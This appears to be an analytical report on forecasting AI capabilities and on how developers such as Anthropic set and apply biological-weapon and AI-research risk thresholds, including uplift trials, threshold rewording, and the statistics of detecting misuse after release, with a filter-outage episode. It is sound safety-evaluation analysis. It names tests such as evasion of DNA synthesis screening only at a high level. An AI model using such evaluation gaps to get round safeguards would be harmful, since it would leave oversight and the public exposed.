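The group's scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, made predictions specific enough to check. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. They later raised the figure to about 75%. In August, uplift in AI software research was much further behind than the other measures, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting value. In November, the group calculated from METR's report that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. This reversal within three months is probably due as much to the difficulty of measuring uplift as to real progress.

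Forecasts of what people would achieve with AI have a worse record, based on the two randomized trials where researchers collected them. In METR's trial, experts predicted that AI would save developers a lot of time, but it slowed them down. In the other, experts expected about five times as many novices with AI to complete the core laboratory work as actually did. Two trials with models from 2025 are too few to show how much to adjust such forecasts in general, but both forecasts were too optimistic, as would be expected if forecasters rely too much on what AI can do in tests.

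If Patel is right, AI companies will keep making faster progress for a given amount of computing power. Testing this requires figures for the compute used in experiments as well as in training. A company could also randomly assign some research teams to an older model for a few months and compare their results with those of other teams. Progress at companies with weaker internal models is also relevant. Tadepalli argues that Google DeepMind's recent return to the front is evidence that AI uplift is not decisive.

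Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended evaluations regularly with better models. If experts start to accept the papers, the chasm is narrowing. Testing their claim about society requires different data, such as how long organizations take to adopt a new capability and how much finished work they produce with it. One study already supports that claim. It found that coding agents increased the amount of code but not of finished software, because human review absorbed the gains, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which cites a report by Ars Technica.

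Evaluators could also test each new model on a standard benchmark and a fixed set of real projects, with experts judging the results. Two rounds a year apart would show whether the gap between benchmark and project performance was stable or growing. A stable gap would delay the forecast date by a fixed number of months, while a growing gap would delay distant milestones more than near ones.

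## Effects on risk thresholds

AI developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of measured or judged capability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. A transfer error that moves a forecast by only a year or two can put an estimate on the wrong side of a threshold and reverse a safety decision.

### What the thresholds describe

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines its thresholds by what a model would make possible in the world, not by test scores. A model crosses the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the threshold for novel weapons if a well-funded team could use it in place of a rare world-leading specialist. The threshold for AI research is met if either models could replace all of Anthropic's research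 scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or automation has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

Applying the weapons thresholds requires using results from trial participants to estimate how much a model would help attackers. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

Other developers use similar language. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) treats Anthropic's threshold for known weapons as equivalent to OpenAI's "High" capability level and the first uplift level in Google DeepMind's framework. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, under most developers' frameworks a model crosses the threshold only if it gives non-experts expert-level instruction, the help is reliable enough to produce and deploy a weapon, and the uplift is material.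 People can disagree about whether a particular number counts as "material" or "significant".

The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under early versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026, it has promised to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

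### Biology: Opus 4 and its successors

In 2025, Anthropic ran a controlled trial of how much its models helped people plan how to acquire biological weapons. The uplift ratio for Claude Opus 4 was 2.53. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), notes that such a trial is less valuable if outsiders can't examine its methods.

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company had to show that a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold before releasing it, or else put stronger safeguards in place. A ratio of 2.53 on written plans makes it hard to argue that a model is far from being able to significantly help someone build a weapon, though it doesn't prove that the model can. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards while still unsure whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, according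 to gentic.news.

The practical meaning of the 2.53 ratio in Anthropic's trial was uncertain. The two studies of novices compared earlier suggested that AI's effect on computer tasks was about 2.5 times its effect in the laboratory, with a range from 1.2 to 5.3. If the same gap applied to Anthropic's trial, a rough calculation would put the equivalent laboratory ratio at about 1.0, with a range from 0.5 to 2.1.

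The evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) comes mainly from automated tests and expert ratings. Three of the tests concern known weapons.

| Test | Result for Mythos 5.1 | Level Anthropic considers notable |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the average for experts |
| Evading DNA synthesis screening | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | All criteria for all 10 |

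The model works alone in these tests, so the scores don't measure uplift. Anthropic plans to drop the third test because it doubts that a good score means a design would work biologically. The company finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 has crossed the threshold for known weapons, and treats the model as if it had. This assumption adds relatively little burden because earlier models already had the corresponding safeguards.

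The judgment on novel weapons relies more on human experts. Biology experts gave the model a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time, and no expert has yet rated any of Anthropic's models as equal to a world-leading specialist. In a separate exercise, five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned a defense against an engineered crop disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of other biologists. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but no group tried it without one, so this wasn't tested.

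Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 doesn't cross the threshold for novel weapons, partly because it makes mistakes that only experts catch and rarely produces original ideas. But in May 2026, Anthropic had changed this threshold from AI that could "significantly help" threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In its August risk report, Anthropic said its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The conclusion about Mythos 5.1 may therefore depend on the new wording.

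Anthropic said it made the change to track the threat more closely, and it expanded the biology safeguards on Mythos 5 and 5.1 despite its verdict. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) objects that developers should honor thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count, because pressure to release a model encourages rationalization. The objection is strongest when a developer rewrites a threshold as its models approach it. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers report which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. This would make it easier to tell whether a developer changed a threshold to correct it or to back away from it.

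### AI research: a doubling of what?

Anthropic considers the acceleration of AI progress dramatic if automation is plausibly a substantial cause and capabilities advance at twice both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. Twice the rate means two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold increase. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold increase.

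Doubling researchers' output wouldn't be enough. By Kwa's conversion from researcher uplift to the pace of research, described earlier, doubling the pace requires a researcher uplift of

2^(1/0.55) = 3.5

The exponent of 0.55 is itself uncertain. The required uplift would be 5.7 with an exponent of 0.4 and 2.7 with one of 0.7.

Kwa finds the high requirement alarming, since an uplift of 3.5 would basically require AI to automate more than 90% of coding. Growth in computing power would also speed up research without counting toward the threshold. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would be about five times as fast, but AI assistance would account for only a doubling of speed.

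In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold concerns the actual pace of progress, not the pace compared with a world without AI tools. If AI doubled the pace while other sources of progress slowed by half, the overall pace would stay the same and would not cross the threshold. Anthropic argues that the trend might then continue instead of accelerating. Kwa's figure doesn't allow for such a slowdown. If other sources of progress slowed by a fifth, AI would have to multiply the pace by 2.5 to double it overall, which would take a researcher uplift of 5.3.

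Measuring the pace is also difficult. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed its earlier AI research threshold required more subjective assessments than it would like. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's determination that month rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff because models had reached the top of most of the relevant tests. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, 17% of all staff could still disagree.

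By September, Anthropic was also using CoBench, an internal test in which models diagnose real problems that Anthropic's engineers had solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. thezvi gives scores of 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2, a stronger model that Anthropic uses only internally.

Anthropic tracks the pace of progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, with a 95% interval from 158.2 to 169.0. By thezvi's estimate, 1.5 points is about a month of progress, so the interval covers about seven months. Some of the error probably affects all models alike and cancels in comparisons, but a single release is still weak evidence of whether the pace has doubled.

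In September, Anthropic found that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, but noted that its indicators lag. METR's October estimate of a twofold acceleration is right at the threshold, and its plausible range includes values above and below it. The estimate is also for well-defined tasks, while the threshold concerns capabilities overall. If progress on open-ended tasks has accelerated less, the overall acceleration may still be some way below the threshold.

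### The chance of exceeding a limit

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework* replaces vague wording with a fixed test. Uplift counts as material only if AI improves both new and revised attack plans on the same measure. Each improvement must be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and at least 10% of the measure's scale. In the paper's study, 527 non-experts wrote or revised plans with or without a pre-release AI model, and experts scored the plans. Only the uplift on radiological plans met this standard. After the developer added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the threshold in a retest.

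A clear rule like this is hard to reinterpret later, but it counts a missed effect as no effect. For new plans, each comparison involved about 45 people with AI and 90 without. By a standard approximation, a comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, or 0.7 after correcting for 20 comparisons. Smaller effects would usually go undetected. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) instead recommends prioritizing the detection of real effects, with lenient corrections and a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety.

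The framework gives only a yes or no, but an interval can be used to estimate the probability that uplift exceeds a limit. In the laboratory trial with mid-2025 models, the interval for the ratio of success rates was 0.74 to 2.62. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve, fits this interval with a median of 1.39 and a log standard deviation of 0.32. Applying the result to real attackers adds uncertainty. The last column below assumes a log standard deviation of 0.5 for this step, which means that the ratio could easily be 1.6 times higher or lower among real attackers. The 0.5 value is not estimated from data.

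| Uplift limit | Chance of exceeding it in the trial setting | Chance with assumed transfer uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 85% | 71% |
| 2 | 13% | 27% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.004% | 1.6% |

The transfer assumption doubles the chance of exceeding a twofold limit but multiplies the chance of exceeding a fivefold limit by about 400. The higher the limit, the more the estimated chance of exceeding it depends on the assumption rather than on the trial. The calculation also assumes that attackers gain, on average, as much as the trial's novices. The chance of exceeding a twofold limit would be 53% if attackers typically gained one and a half times as much, and 10% if they gained two thirds as much.

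*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes requiring safeguards when the 90th percentile of simulated uplift exceeds a limit chosen in advance, such as two. In the illustration, the central estimate is only 1.4, but the 90th percentile is 2.1 without transfer uncertainty and 3.0 with it, so the rule would require safeguards in both cases with a limit of two.

The proposed rule concerns the chance of completing a whole attack, not a typical laboratory task. Suppose an attack has three essential stages, and people who reach them succeed 90%, 80% and 5% of the time. The chance of completing all three is 3.6%. If AI raises the first two rates to 99% and 95%, the overall chance rises to 4.7%, about 1.3 times as high. If AI instead doubles only the last rate, to 10%, the overall chance doubles. Evaluators therefore need uplift estimates for the hardest stages, which are missing, according to the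 paper.

### Deciding when the evidence gives only a range

The evidence often supports only a range for uplift. Suppose the range is 1.2 to 3 and the risk threshold is 2. A developer that acts on the upper bound would add safeguards. It doesn't have to guess where in the range the true value lies, and it has a reason to run better studies, since a narrower range could show that the safeguards are unnecessary. But when there is hardly any evidence, the upper bound is very high, so every untested model would need the strictest safeguards.

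Another approach is to compare expected losses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives a rule from L, the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. If p is the probability that the model is unsafe, the developer should release it only if

p / (1 − p) ≤ 1/L

The same rule applies to safeguards if L is how many times worse a missed danger is than unnecessary safeguards. If p is 13%, the developer should add safeguards when a missed danger would be more than 6.7 times as bad. If p is 27%, the threshold is 2.7 times. A developer with only bounds has no p, but it can use L to calculate how sure it must be that uplift is below the limit before it leaves safeguards out. If a missed danger is 100 times as bad, it must be about 99% sure.

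Reaching such confidence can take many tests. In the paper's calculation for L = 100 and even prior odds, a clean result must cover at least 915 tests if the harm rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

The developer could also pay for better evidence. Suppose p is 27%, and the loss over a model's lifetime is 1 unit from unnecessary safeguards and 10 from a missed danger. The expected loss is 0.73 with safeguards and 2.7 without them, so the developer should add them for now. A study that immediately settled whether the safeguards were needed would be worth up to 0.73 units, because it would remove the expected loss from unnecessary safeguards. A study that settled this halfway through the model's lifetime would be worth half as much. Studies are therefore worth more when they are quick, or when their results also apply to later models.

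The main argument for precaution is that a missed danger can be catastrophic and irreversible, while a developer can later remove safeguards that prove unnecessary. Missing evidence can also be mistaken for evidence of safety. gentic.news argues that measurement gaps bias verdicts toward "not crossed" when a threshold is assessed, and that intermediate warning levels would help.

The opposing argument is that even reversible safeguards have drawbacks. Anthropic's expanded biology safeguards restrict research that has both beneficial and harmful uses, so they can hinder people working on vaccines as well as would-be attackers. If weak evidence always triggers burdensome measures, developers also have more reason to rewrite their thresholds. It makes sense to require less evidence for reversible measures that impose little burden than for withholding a model. Anthropic's decision to expand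 safeguards without declaring the novel-weapons threshold crossed roughly follows this approach.

### Updating after release

Evidence from real use can correct a pre-release estimate. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, graphs of linked probabilities that analysts can update as real-world observations arrive. A period without detected misuse should lower the estimate more when the developer can detect a larger share of misuse.

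Suppose there is a 27% chance that uplift exceeds the limit. The developer expects an average of four serious attempts a year to misuse the model if uplift exceeds the limit, and one if it doesn't. After a year with no detected attempts, the chance that uplift exceeds the limit falls to 2% if monitoring catches every attempt, but only to 22% if it catches a tenth of them. Attempts with stolen copies of the model might never appear in the developer's logs.

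Detected cases of misuse are also hard to interpret. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) tries to judge how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of each actor's activities. According to WDBO (2026), the cases include attempts to use Anthropic's models for research that could have led to biological weapons. The cases show that people attempt misuse, but with no comparison group, nobody knows how far they would have got without AI.

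Safeguards also hide part of the evidence. If a filter blocks a request, the log shows the attempt but not what the answer would have enabled. A year without harm is therefore evidence about the model and its filters together, and doesn't show that the filters are unnecessary.

A fault at Anthropic created a partial test of unfiltered use. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological-weapons filters did not run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges. The same fault switched off the logging of flagged conversations. Anthropic later used another model to search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

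If the search caught every case, finding no misuse among 50,000 people means that probably fewer than one in 17,000 misused the access. That isn't very reassuring if would-be attackers are one in a million. Contractors who do feedback work may also be quite different from people seeking help with a weapon. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low. It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems remain unknown.
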